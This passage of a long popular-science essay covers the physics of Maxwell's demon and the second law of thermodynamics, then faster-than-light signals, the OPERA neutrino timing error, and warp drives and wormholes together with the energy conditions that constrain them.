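Richard Feynman later worked out why it doesn't. To move forward by one tooth, the wheel has to lift the pawl, which takes energy *E*. At temperature *T*, the chance that random motion supplies this much energy is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*). The pawl also jiggles, and the chance that it lifts by itself and lets the wheel slip back depends on *E* and *T* in the same way. If the wheel and the pawl are at the same temperature, the forward and backward steps cancel. If the pawl is colder, it lifts by itself less often and the wheel does turn, but then the device is an ordinary heat engine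 running on a temperature difference. According to Whitney, other physicists have since criticised and improved Feynman's analysis without changing its conclusion.

### Szilard's engine and the cost of erasing

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard described an engine in which the demon has to answer only one yes-or-no question. The engine is a box that contains one molecule and sits in surroundings at temperature *T*.

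1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It finds out which half the molecule is in.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by bouncing against it, pushes it towards the empty half and lifts the weight. Heat from the surroundings keeps the molecule at temperature *T*.
4. When the molecule has the whole box again, the demon removes the partition and starts over.

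One molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*. Adding up pressure times change in volume as the gas grows from *V*/2 to *V* gives

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle. All of it comes from heat at a single temperature, and the box ends each cycle in the state it started in.

Szilard inferred from the second law that finding the molecule must produce at least as much entropy as the engine removes, but he didn't identify a mechanism. In 1951 Léon Brillouin suggested one. To see the molecule against the glow of its warm surroundings, the demon has to illuminate it with photons that each carry much more energy than *kT*, and absorbing this light produces more entropy than the demon can remove. But this argument covers only measurements made with light. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, later argued that in principle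 a demon's measurement doesn't have to produce any minimum amount of entropy.

Bennett's own answer was that the demon, unless its memory is infinite, must eventually erase old records to make room for new ones, because each cycle leaves it with another record of "left" or "right". Bennett's IBM colleague Rolf Landauer had argued in 1961 that erasing a record necessarily releases heat.

To see why erasure takes work, suppose the memory is also a box with one molecule in it, where the left half stands for 0 and the right half for 1. Erasing the memory means getting the molecule into the left half, whichever half it started in. The demon can remove the partition, so that the molecule wanders through the whole box, and then push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. This is step 3 of Szilard's engine run backwards, so it takes *kT* ln 2 of work, exactly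 as much as the engine produced, and that work passes into the surroundings as heat.

A more general derivation starts from entropy. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, and a memory that certainly holds 0 has none. Erasing a bit therefore lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2. If total entropy can't fall, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least this much. At temperature *T*, this requires releasing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat into them, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 kelvin. The same minimum applies when a computer erases a bit, though present chips use far more energy.

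A demon that starts with a large blank memory can produce net work from the heat of its surroundings until the memory is full. This doesn't violate the Kelvin-Planck statement, because work isn't the only result. The demon has also used up its blank memory, much as an engine uses up fuel.

### Disputes about why the law holds

Many physicists accept Bennett's answer, and de Oliveira Junior and colleagues treat the demon as defeated. The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton disagree. They object that the usual derivation of Landauer's principle, like the entropy argument above, assumes the second law, so using the principle to defend that law is circular. The box example avoids this circularity, but it shows how much energy is needed for only one way of erasing. Earman and Norton also doubt that measurement can be done without dissipating energy. Bennett had sketched a delicately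 balanced device that the pressure of the molecule would tip to one side or the other. They reply that anything light enough for one molecule to tip would rock wildly from its own thermal motion, as Smoluchowski's trapdoor does.

Whitney concedes that the argument is circular but still thinks it is useful. It replaces a question about every conceivable demon, including brains and computers, with one about resetting a single bit, which physicists can study using mechanics alone. If such a simple process could break the second law, we would probably see violations everywhere, and he knows of no serious proposal for erasing a bit that would break it. This is good reason to believe that demons fail, but it doesn't prove that they do.

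It may not matter much whether measuring or erasing requires the work. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda showed that the fixed minimum applies to the total work of measuring and erasing, not to erasing alone, so a memory that takes little work to erase must take a lot to write to.

An experiment by the physicist Mark Raizen, published in 2009, illustrates the disagreement. It used laser light as a one-way door that opened only for atoms coming from one side. These atoms first met an excitation beam and scattered photons out of it, which opened the door. Each scattered photon left the orderly beam in an unpredictable direction, so the light gained entropy as the door sorted the atoms, which both sides accept. Eric Lutz and Sergio Ciliberto, who defend Bennett's answer, describe the scattered photons as storing information about the atoms. Kastner objects that the entropy rose when the light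 detected the atoms, and that nobody had erased anything. Bennett's supporters could reply that the photons are a memory that the experimenters never reset, because the laser keeps supplying fresh ones.

Kastner wants to base the second law on quantum theory. By the uncertainty principle, confining a particle more tightly increases the minimum spread of its momentum. When the demon slides the partition into Szilard's box, it halves the spread of the molecule's position and so, she argues, doubles the spread of its momentum. She identifies the molecule's entropy with its uncertainty in momentum, so the entropy rises by *k* ln 2, exactly enough to cancel the demon's gain. This happens as soon as the partition goes in, whether or not anyone checks which side the molecule is on. Maxwell's original demon fails because measuring a molecule's speed precisely enough to sort it makes its position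 so uncertain that it can't fit through the hole.

The calculation for Szilard's box assumes that the molecule has roughly the smallest momentum spread quantum theory allows. But for a nitrogen molecule at room temperature in a box one micrometre wide, the spread due to heat is about 40,000 times larger. Halving the box would hardly change this thermal spread, so it is not clear where the extra *k* ln 2 would come from under ordinary conditions.

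Her other argument addresses an older problem, which is that the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. For every motion of molecules that raises entropy, a reversed motion lowers it. Ludwig Boltzmann's 1872 proof that entropy increases got around this by assuming that molecular collisions are random, which classical mechanics doesn't justify. Kastner thinks quantum jumps, the unpredictable transitions of atoms between energy levels, supply real randomness. Many physicists instead trace the increase in entropy to the very low entropy of the early universe. Both sides still expect the zeromotor to fail.

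### Claims that the law fails

A few researchers doubt that the second law holds. The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker argue that Maxwell's demon is compatible with the laws of mechanics and that erasing a memory need not produce entropy, but they claim only that such a demon is possible in principle.

The physicist A. V. Nikulov thinks that violations of the second law have already happened in the laboratory. Below a certain temperature, some metals become superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance. If one of them cools in a magnetic field, currents form on its surface and push the field out of the metal. This is called the Meissner effect, and physicists have known of it since 1933. When the metal warms up again, the currents stop. Nikulov argues in *The law of entropy increase and the Meissner effect* (2022) that resistance stops them and turns their energy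 into heat. If the metal cools again, the currents come back without a battery. Nikulov concludes that heat has turned back into the energy of a current, which the second law forbids.

The usual reply goes back to the Dutch physicist Willem Keesom, who wrote in 1934 that the currents must die away before resistance returns, so that they produce no heat. Nikulov (2026) argues in *Belief in thermodynamics has provoked false thermodynamics of superconductors* that the standard theory of superconductivity has never explained how the currents could do this. The physicist Jorge Hirsch agrees, but he keeps the second law and instead rejects the standard theory, at least in its present form, in favour of his own.

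Even if Nikulov and Hirsch are right about the inconsistency, it doesn't show which assumption is false. The error is much more likely to be in an incomplete account of how currents die away in a warming metal than in a law that has held up in every engine and refrigerator anyone has built. A device that delivered net work over many cycles from surroundings at one temperature would settle the matter, but nobody has built one. The physicists Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason, whom Nikulov quotes, wrote that any reproducible violation of the law would solve the world's energy problems "at one stroke".

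Nikulov also complains that scientists accept the second law on faith, having inherited it from people who knew nothing of modern physics. He is right that the Paris academicians of 1775 could not have justified it. But Carnot found his limit while he still thought heat was a fluid, and the limit held after physicists discovered that heat is molecular motion. They had to weaken the law to allow for chance fluctuations, but it still ruled out a steady gain of work. Since the law kept making correct predictions after its original explanation failed, its success probably doesn't depend on that explanation.

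No known engine in nature runs on heat at a single temperature. Living things are no exception, even though they build order out of disorder. Plants depend on sunlight, which comes from a source at about 6,000 kelvin, and they release heat into surroundings at about 300 kelvin, as Whitney notes. Animals get their energy by eating plants or each other.

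## Signals and ships faster than light

Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about 26,000 years to reach the centre of the galaxy. A faster-than-light ship or signal would carry matter or a message between two places sooner than light in empty space could. Most physicists think special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905, rules this out. The best-known argument, based on energy, doesn't fully prove that. A stronger argument, based on the order of events, depends on premises that physicists have tested extensively.

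Some things can move faster than light without carrying matter or information. If someone on Earth sweeps a laser across the Moon in a hundredth of a second, the spot crosses about 3,500 kilometres of ground at 350,000 kilometres per second, compared with 300,000 for light. But the spot consists of different photons arriving from Earth one after another, so a person at one edge of the Moon can't use it to send a message to the other edge. Chashchina and Silagadze (2021), in *Relativity 4-ever?*, note that Einstein's argument doesn't exclude this kind of motion.

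### The energy argument

In special relativity, an object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy

*K* = *mc*² (1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) − 1),

where *c* is the speed of light. At everyday speeds this is almost exactly the ½*mv*² of school physics. At 99 percent of light speed, the square root is 0.141 and the bracket comes to 6.09. For one kilogram, *mc*² is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the kinetic energy is about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, as much as 130 million tonnes of TNT release. The school formula would give less than a tenth of that. Reaching 99.9 percent takes more than three times as much energy, and reaching 99.99 percent more than triples it again. As *v* approaches *c*, the energy grows without limit.

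Building up speed in stages can't take a ship past the speed of light. If a ship moving at 0.9*c* launches a probe forwards at 0.9*c* relative to itself, the probe's speed relative to Earth is (0.9 + 0.9)/(1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.994*c*. This is true for any engine or fuel, because the formulas don't depend on either.

Einstein's 1905 formula shows only that nothing can accelerate from below light speed to above it, though he concluded that faster speeds "have no possibility of existence". The physicist George Sudarshan compared this conclusion to that of a demographer who finds fewer and fewer people towards the top of the Himalayas and decides that nobody lives north of them. The people of Central Asia were born there and didn't have to climb over the mountains, and a particle that had always travelled faster than light would likewise not have to accelerate past light speed.

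In 1962 Sudarshan and two colleagues proposed particles that travel faster than light from the moment they are created. Gerald Feinberg later named them tachyons. Above light speed the square root in the energy formula is imaginary, so a tachyon's mass must also be imaginary for its energy to be real. This isn't an immediate contradiction, because nobody could bring a tachyon to rest and weigh it. A tachyon would speed up as it lost energy, and slowing it to light speed would take infinite energy, just as accelerating ordinary matter to light speed would.

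*Tachyons Before Tachyons* (Kragh, 2025) traces the idea back to Lev Strum, a Soviet physicist who argued in 1923 that relativity permits faster-than-light signals. He was almost forgotten after Stalin's government executed him in 1936. Research on tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light, peaked in 1978. Every search for them failed, and theorists could not reconcile them with quantum mechanics. Quantum theory does allow fields with an imaginary mass, but such fields are unstable, and disturbances in them spread no faster than light.

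The assumptions behind special relativity don't imply that nothing can go faster than light. *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality* (Liberati, Sonego and Visser, 2001) distinguishes an *invariant* speed, which all observers measure to be the same, from a *maximum* speed. It assumes that space and time are uniform, that space is the same in all directions, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that two events in one place happen in the same order for everyone. These assumptions lead to the equations of relativity and to an invariant speed, which experiments show to be that of light, but not to a maximum speed.

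### A reply that arrives before the message

The stronger argument involves two observers, Anna and Ben, who are flying apart at 0.6 of light speed. Each has a transmitter whose signals travel at four times light speed relative to the sender. Distances are in light years and times are in years, so light speed is 1.

1. Anna sends a message, which catches up with Ben when he is 10 light years away in her frame of reference. It takes 10/4 = 2.5 years.
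2. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Here the disagreement is the relative speed times the distance, or 0.6 × 10 = 6 years. In Anna's frame, Ben receives the message 2.5 years after she sends it. In his frame, the moment he receives it is also the moment when Anna's clock shows 3.5 years *before* she sends it.
3. Ben replies at once. In his frame Anna is 8 light years away and receding at 0.6, so a signal of speed 4 gains on her at 3.4 and needs 8/3.4 = 2.35 years to reach her.
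4. In Ben's frame Anna's clock runs at 0.8 of the normal rate, so it advances only 1.88 years in that time. The reply reaches her 3.5 − 1.88, or about 1.6 years, before she sends her message.

In general, if the observers separate at speed *v*, the signals travel at speed *a*, and Ben is at distance *L* in Anna's frame when he gets the message, then the time from sending the message to receiving the reply is

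*T* = *L* [1/*a* + (1 − *av*)/(*a* − *v*)].

This is negative if *v* is greater than 2*a*/(1 + *a*²). For *a* = 4 the threshold is 8/17, or 0.47. Slower signals need faster observers, and for *a* = 1.1 the threshold is above 0.995. But the threshold is below 1 for every signal faster than light, so a fast enough pair of observers can always send a reply into the past. *Velocity requirements for causality violation* (2013) reaches the same conclusion and points out that the reply could switch off the transmitter before it sends the original signal.

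That produces a contradiction if Anna has decided to send her message only if she hasn't already received a reply, because she then sends it if and only if she doesn't send it. *Breaching the light barrier without paradoxes* (2025) treats this two-way exchange as the most significant thought experiment against tachyons.

### The premises

The argument assumes that Ben's transmitter works for him exactly as Anna's works for her, which follows from the principle that the laws of physics are the same in every frame. It also assumes that people can choose what they send and can read what arrives. Finally, it assumes that nobody can send a message to their own past.

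Einstein relied on this last assumption in an earlier version of the argument, in 1907. He saw no purely logical contradiction in an effect preceding its cause, but he thought the idea "conflicts so absolutely with the character of all our experience" that faster-than-light signals must be impossible. His conclusion therefore rests on experience, which has been remarkably consistent on this point.

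Early tachyon theorists instead questioned whether the signals would be usable. An observer who would see a tachyon travel back in time would also assign it negative energy, and could redescribe it as a tachyon with positive energy travelling forward in time in the opposite direction. On this view, Anna may describe an event as receiving a tachyon while another observer describes it as emitting one, and nothing has gone into the past. This may work for a single particle, but it works badly for a message. Liberati and colleagues point out that people don't identify causes by time order alone. A television broadcast causes the picture on the set, and the reverse would require an extraordinary coincidence among events in the set and at the station. If Anna transmits a poem, redescribing Ben's receiver as the source doesn't explain why it emitted the poem she had just written.

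The remaining way to avoid the paradox is to give up the equality of frames. Suppose signals travel at four times light speed only relative to one preferred frame, and Anna is at rest in it. Her message takes 2.5 years to travel the 10 light years to Ben, and his reply takes another 2.5 years to return, so she receives it 5 years after sending her message. In Ben's frame her message still arrives before she sends it, but neither of them gets a message from their own future. Liberati and colleagues show that no paradox can arise if there is one frame in which every signal travels forward in time.

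Their physical example is the Scharnhorst effect. Quantum theory predicts that light moving between two parallel metal plates, at right angles to them, travels slightly faster than *c*. For plates a micrometre apart, the gain is about 2 parts in 10³², far too small to measure. The basic laws are still the same in every frame, but the plates are at rest in only one, which serves as the preferred frame.

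*Superluminal propagation of light in gravitational field and non-causal signals* objects that two sets of emitters moving in opposite directions would each have their own frame and could together send a signal into the past. Liberati and colleagues reply that simple versions of this arrangement either require plates to pass through each other or depend on what happens at the plates' edges, where the calculation breaks down. For the general case, they rely on Stephen Hawking's conjecture that physics always prevents causal loops. Their defence is convincing for one pair of plates but less secure for several.

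Nobody could build a useful transmitter from the Scharnhorst effect. Such a transmitter would need a preferred frame that extends across interstellar space, and the natural candidate is the frame in which the oldest light in the universe looks the same in every direction. The solar system moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to that frame. If the speed of light differed from the highest speed that matter can approach, this motion should make light travel at slightly different speeds in different directions on Earth. Chashchina and Silagadze report that experiments have found no such directional difference and limit any gap between the speed of light and matter's maximum speed to less than 3 parts in 10²².

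Chashchina and Silagadze still see a loophole, because there might be hidden particles that barely interact with ordinary matter and have a higher speed limit of their own. Tests on light and ordinary matter wouldn't reveal that limit. But there is no evidence for these particles, and the more weakly they interact with matter, the harder it would be to send a message with them.

### Why entanglement carries no message

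Quantum entanglement can't be used to send signals faster than light, although it seems to offer a way to do so. Two photons can be entangled so that, if Anna and Ben test their polarisation with filters set at the same angle, both photons pass or both are blocked, however far apart they are. Bell's theorem showed that local hidden variables can't explain all such correlations, which is why it can seem that Anna could signal to Ben by choosing her filter's angle.

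But Ben can't tell what she chose. Suppose her filter is at an angle θ to his. Half the time her photon passes, and his then passes with probability cos²θ. The other half of the time hers is blocked, and his passes with probability sin²θ. His overall chance is

½ cos²θ + ½ sin²θ = ½,

whatever the angle. It is also ½ if she makes no measurement at all. Ben sees a random sequence of passes and blocks, and so does Anna. The correlation shows up only when they compare their lists, and for that one of them has to send the other an ordinary message. Anna can't force her photon to pass, either. If she could, she would control Ben's results as well.

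Ben also cannot work out what Anna did by making thousands of copies of his photon and measuring them at different angles, because quantum mechanics does not allow any device to copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. More generally, the no-communication theorem shows that no measurement Anna could make would send Ben a signal. The theorem's main assumption is that quantum mechanics gives the right probabilities, which experiments have supported very well.

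### The neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011 an experiment appeared to show neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, travelling faster than light. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of them through 730 kilometres of rock to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 thousandths of a second to cover that distance. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, a lead of about 18 metres. *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (Ma, 2012) gives the uncertainties as 6.9 nanoseconds from statistics and 7.4 from known sources of systematic error, which put the result six standard deviations away from light speed.

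The team had found no mistake after months of checks, and asked other physicists to look for one. Critics suspected that the beam's long pulses had caused an error, because nobody could tell when within a pulse a given neutrino had set out. CERN therefore sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, and about 20 neutrinos again arrived some 60 nanoseconds early. The shorter pulses removed that possible source of error, but the new test used the same clocks and cables as the old one.

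An observation from 1987 already gave reason to doubt OPERA's result. Detectors on Earth had picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before its light arrived. If those neutrinos had been as fast as OPERA's seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But they had far less energy than OPERA's, so they didn't rule out an effect that grows with energy. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow objected more directly that neutrinos moving that much faster than light should lose energy along the way by producing electron-positron pairs, so the most energetic ones could not have reached the detector with the energies OPERA measured.

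The mistake was in an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to the underground detector. In December 2011 the team remeasured the fibre's delay and found it 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) attributes the extra delay to a badly connected cable, which let too little light through, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. The detector's clock therefore ran late and recorded the neutrinos as arriving too early.

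Correcting for this made the neutrinos appear slower than light, which was also wrong. Giacomelli (2012), in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*, recalls a "strange and chaotic discussion" in which a young colleague hoped that there wasn't a second error. An oscillator in the clock was in fact running slightly fast, and this second error had partly hidden the effect of the cable. With both corrections, the lead shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, which was less than the uncertainty. Cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector showed that the timing had been wrong since August 2008.

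In May 2012 CERN sent a new beam of short pulses, and OPERA timed it with improved equipment. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reports a lead over light of 0.6 nanoseconds, with uncertainties of 0.4 (statistical) and 3.0 (systematic). Three other experiments at Gran Sasso also found speeds consistent with that of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*. The original six standard deviations were a valid measure of how unlikely the result was only if the team had allowed for every important source of error, and it had not allowed for a loose connector.

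### Tests with high-energy light

Lorentz invariance includes the principle that the laws of physics are the same in every steadily moving frame. Some theories of quantum gravity predict that it fails slightly at very high energies, so that a photon's speed depends on its energy.

If very energetic photons travelled faster than *c*, those above a certain energy would quickly decay into an electron and a positron or split into several weaker photons, and none would survive a journey across the galaxy. LHAASO, an observatory 4,410 metres up in the mountains of Sichuan, detects such photons from the showers of particles they produce in the atmosphere. In *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3*, published in November 2026, Cao, Aharonian and colleagues report photons of up to 3.7 million billion electronvolts (a photon of visible light has about two) from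 a double star about 29,000 light years away.

They found no sign of a cutoff and excluded one below about 3 million billion electronvolts with 95 percent confidence. If a photon's extra speed grows in proportion to its energy, this limit means that a photon at that energy could exceed *c* by no more than about 1 part in 10¹⁹, gaining at most about a tenth of a microsecond over the 29,000-year journey. If the extra speed grows with the square of the energy, the limit at that energy is about 5 parts in 10²². The result depends heavily on the two most energetic photons, but these are unlikely to have come from other sources, because the team expected only about 0.014 such events in that energy range.

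Song and Ma (2025), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation from Gamma-Ray Bursts*, claim that the speed of light does vary, with high-energy photons travelling more slowly than low-energy ones. They compared the arrival times of 17 high-energy photons from 10 gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and very distant explosions, with those of low-energy photons from the same bursts. They reject a constant speed of light at 3.1 standard deviations or more. LHAASO's result from the double star doesn't refute this, because slower photons would not decay in the same way.

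Nobody knows when each photon left its source, and this is the weak point of Song and Ma's analysis. They assume that the head start or delay at the source changes linearly with energy, and they fit that line and the speed of light together. In their best fit, the most energetic photon left about 47 minutes before the low-energy light and lost most of that lead on the way. A different account of how bursts produce light could remove the effect. Other groups have used the timing of light from gamma-ray bursts, including the burst that produced this photon, to set limits on any variation in speed. OPERA's false result was about twice as many standard deviations from the accepted value as this one. Even if Song and Ma are right, slower photons wouldn't give anyone a faster signal, though they would cast doubt on the equality of frames, which the two-way paradox depends on.

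### Crossing the galaxy in a lifetime

Relativity also makes long journeys shorter for the people on board. A clock moving at speed *v* runs slow by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which is 0.141 at 99 percent of light speed. A ship at that speed takes 101 years to reach a star 100 light years away, but its crew age about 14 years.

The neutrino beam at CERN depends on time dilation. The neutrinos come mostly from the decay of particles called pions, which last an average of 26 nanoseconds at rest. Even at light speed, they would travel only about 8 metres in that time. In the beam, time dilation makes them last about 190 times longer, so they travel hundreds of metres down a tunnel before decaying.

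A ship could reach the centre of the galaxy in about 20 years of its crew's time if it accelerated at 1 *g* (the acceleration of gravity on Earth) for half the journey and slowed down at the same rate for the other half. Special relativity allows this, but even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into a beam of light, would need about 700,000 tonnes of fuel for every kilogram it delivered. To reach a star 100 light years away and stop there, it would need about 11 tonnes per kilogram, and the trip would take 9 years of the crew's time.

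Time dilation could in principle let someone reach a distant planet within a lifetime without outrunning light. But about 26,000 years would pass on Earth while a crew travelled to the centre of the galaxy, and their first message from there would take another 26,000 years to arrive. Leaving aside possible shortcuts through curved spacetime, trade, government or conversation across such distances would need signals that travel faster than light, which time dilation does not provide.

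## Warp drives and wormholes

General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, reopens the question of faster-than-light travel because it allows the distance between two places to change. Nothing can overtake a ray of light passing right beside it, but this local limit doesn't determine how soon a traveller can reach a distant star, because the space in between might stretch or shrink. The expansion of the universe already carries very distant galaxies apart faster than light, although none of them overtakes the light beside it.

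Physicists have studied two main ways to get around the light-speed limit. A warp drive moves a bubble of space with a ship inside it, and a wormhole is a short tunnel between places that are far apart. The known designs need negative energy, so the case against them depends on what kinds of matter can exist.

### Alcubierre's bubble

Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, described a geometry in which space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. Relativity specifies a geometry with a formula for the interval *ds* between nearby events. For a ship moving in the *x* direction, in units where light speed is 1, Alcubierre's formula is

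*ds*² = −*dt*² + (*dx* − *v f dt*)² + *dy*² + *dz*².

Here *v* is the speed of the bubble, and *f* is a number that equals 1 at the ship and drops to 0 outside the bubble's wall. Where *f* is 0, the equation describes the ordinary flat space of special relativity. At the ship, *f* is 1 and *dx* = *v dt*, so the bracket vanishes and *ds*² = −*dt*². The ship's clock therefore runs at the same rate as clocks on Earth, however large *v* is. The crew feel no acceleration, and a light ray sent forwards still leaves the ship at the speed of light.

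If the bubble speeds up at a constant rate *a* for half the journey and slows down at the same rate for the other half, covering a distance *D* takes about 2√(*D*/*a*). At an acceleration of 16 light years per year per year, a trip to a star 4 light years away takes one year and reaches eight times the speed of light. The geometry sets no upper limit on *a*.

Einstein's equations determine what matter would produce a given spacetime geometry. For this warp bubble, the energy density is negative in a ring around the bubble, at right angles to the direction of travel. It is proportional to the square of the bubble's speed, so even a bubble moving at walking pace would need some negative energy.

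### A tunnel that stays open

In 1985 the astronomer Carl Sagan asked the physicist Kip Thorne to check the science in his novel *Contact*, whose characters travel to the star Vega in under an hour. Black holes were no use, because nothing that falls in can come out. The oldest known wormhole, which physicists had found in the equations for a black hole, pinches shut before even light can cross it. Morris and Thorne, in *Wormholes in spacetime and their use for interstellar travel* (1988), described wormholes that stay open. The simplest has the formula

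*ds*² = −*c*²*dt*² + *dl*² + (*b*² + *l*²)(*dθ*² + sin²*θ* *dφ*²).

The distance *l* runs along the tunnel, negative on one side and positive on the other, while *θ* and *φ* give directions, like latitude and longitude. A sphere around the tunnel at position *l* has radius √(*b*² + *l*²). This radius shrinks to *b* at the throat, the narrowest point, and grows again on the far side. The two ends could be many light years apart by the outside route, while a traveller passes through the throat at an ordinary speed. Thorne's university, Caltech, had used this formula in an exam question in 1985, and very few students noticed that it described a wormhole.

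Light rays passing through the throat converge on the way in and spread apart on the way out. The gravity of ordinary matter only makes rays converge, so the throat needs negative energy to repel them. For a throat one metre in radius, the formula gives a total of about minus the mass of Jupiter. Matt Visser's *Traversable wormholes* (1989) showed that a traveller could pass through some wormholes without touching the matter with negative energy, but the wormhole still needs it.

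### Energy conditions

General relativity doesn't by itself restrict what matter can exist, so physicists add restrictions as separate assumptions called energy conditions. The weak energy condition is that no observer, moving at any speed below that of light, measures a negative energy density. The null energy condition is a similar requirement along the paths of light rays.

For ordinary kinds of matter, with energy density *ρ* at rest and pressure *p* in some direction, an observer moving in that direction at speed *v* measures

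(*ρ* + *p v*²/*c*²) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The weak condition therefore requires that *ρ* and *ρ* + *p* are never negative. The null condition requires only that *ρ* + *p* is never negative, so any matter that violates it also violates the weak condition.

A stretched material has negative pressure, or tension. Morris and Thorne found that the tension in a wormhole's throat must exceed the energy density. If the tension is 25 percent greater, anyone crossing at more than 89 percent of light speed measures negative energy, even if an observer at rest doesn't. A magnetic field's tension along its field lines equals its energy density, so it is exactly at the limit.

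### Negative energy in the laboratory

Quantum fields can violate the weak energy condition, so it is not a law of nature. In the Casimir effect, two parallel metal plates attract each other because they change the quantum fluctuations of the electromagnetic field between them. Quantum theory predicts that the energy density between the plates is lower than that of empty space, which makes it negative. For plates a micrometre apart, it is about −0.0004 joules per cubic metre.

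The plates that produce the Casimir effect have mass, and even a metal layer only a nanometre thick has more than 10²⁰ times as much positive energy as the gap between the plates has negative energy. Olum (1998), in *Superluminal travel requires negative energies*, calculated that light crossing the middle of the gap gets slightly ahead of light on neighbouring paths. He didn't include the gravity of the plates or their supports, so he left open whether light that avoids the plates might arrive even earlier. The Casimir effect shows that negative energy density is possible, but not that anyone could collect enough negative energy to open a wormhole.

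Quantum theory also seems to limit how much negative energy there can be. Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman proved that if an observer in flat, empty space averages the energy density over a time of about *τ*, the result can't be lower than

−3*ħ* / (32π²*c*³*τ*⁴),

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. This is called a quantum inequality. Doubling the time makes the limit sixteen times stricter. Over a nanosecond the average can't fall below about −4 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per cubic metre, and sunlight near Earth has about 10²⁰ times as much positive energy. Casimir plates can hold negative energy indefinitely, so between them the limit can apply only over times too short for light to reach the plates.

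In *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"* (1997), Pfenning and Ford applied the inequality to Alcubierre's bubble, using times so short that the curvature of the wall hardly mattered. They found that the wall of a bubble moving at about light speed can be at most about 100 Planck lengths thick, or 10⁻³³ metres, which is roughly 10¹⁸ times smaller than a proton. The total energy is proportional to *v*²*R*²/*Δ*, where *R* is the bubble's radius and *Δ* its wall thickness, so a thinner wall requires more energy. A bubble 100 metres in radius would need about −6 × 10⁶² kilograms, some ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. If the wall could be a metre thick, their formula would give about half the mass of the Sun.

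Chris Van Den Broeck's *On the (im)possibility of warp bubbles* (1999) describes a bubble shape that requires less energy. The bubble is microscopic on the outside but opens into a large pocket that holds the ship. This reduces the total energy required to the equivalent of a few solar masses, but the energy densities remain enormous, and some parts of the structure are only a few orders of magnitude larger than the Planck length.

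Physicists have proved quantum inequalities for light and several other fields that don't interact with anything. Some unknown kind of matter might not obey them, so Pfenning and Ford's figures are strong evidence against a warp bubble made from known fields, but they don't prove that no bubble can exist.

### Two theorems

Olum proved that faster-than-light travel, as he defined it, requires negative energy whatever the geometry. Such travel is hard to define because a ship can appear to outrun light when it doesn't. In his example, a ship seems to reach any distance in a fixed time, but the space is flat and the supposedly fixed star is really moving towards the ship. His definition requires a path on which a signal arrives earlier than on any neighbouring path. He also assumed that this path passes through at least some matter or tidal force (the uneven pull of gravity).

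Under these assumptions, the weak energy condition must fail somewhere along the path. For one ray to beat its neighbours, rays that start out parallel must not be converging when they arrive, but positive energy makes them converge. Shoshany and Snodgrass found in *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (2023) that many bubbles, including Alcubierre's, don't meet Olum's assumptions, so his theorem doesn't cover them.

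Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021), in *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition*, assumed general relativity and a family of geometries that includes nearly all published warp drives. In this family, space is flat at each instant, clocks that drift with the flow of space all agree, and the flow is smooth and dies away far from the warp bubble. They proved that every physically reasonable bubble of this kind violates the weak energy condition and, with a few further plausible assumptions, the null energy condition too. Changing the theory of gravity wouldn't easily avoid this, since a version of the result applies to the geometry itself.

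### Bubbles with positive energy

Several physicists have nevertheless proposed warp drives that need no negative energy. Two of these proposals are for faster-than-light travel. Erik Lentz argued in *Breaking the Warp Barrier* (2020) that a plasma, a gas of charged particles, could produce a warp bubble of this kind. Shaun Fell and Lavinia Heisenberg proposed other such bubbles in *Positive Energy Warp Drive from Hidden Geometric Structures* (2021).

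Alexey Bobrick and Gianni Martire's positive-energy warp drive would move slower than light (dos Santos Pereira, 2025, *The Warp Drive*). In 2024 Jared Fuchs and colleagues, including Bobrick and Martire, proposed a heavy shell of matter that would carry passengers at a constant speed, also slower than light.

Santiago and colleagues object that the papers by Lentz, by Fell and Heisenberg, and by Bobrick and Martire checked the energy density only for observers who drift with the flow of space, while the weak condition has to hold for every observer. In their family of geometries, the energy density that drifting observers measure also adds up to zero or less over all space, so if it is positive in one place it must be negative in another. Lentz replied in *Hyper-Fast Positive Energy Warp Drives* (2022) that this argument doesn't apply to his bubble because its energy density isn't smooth.

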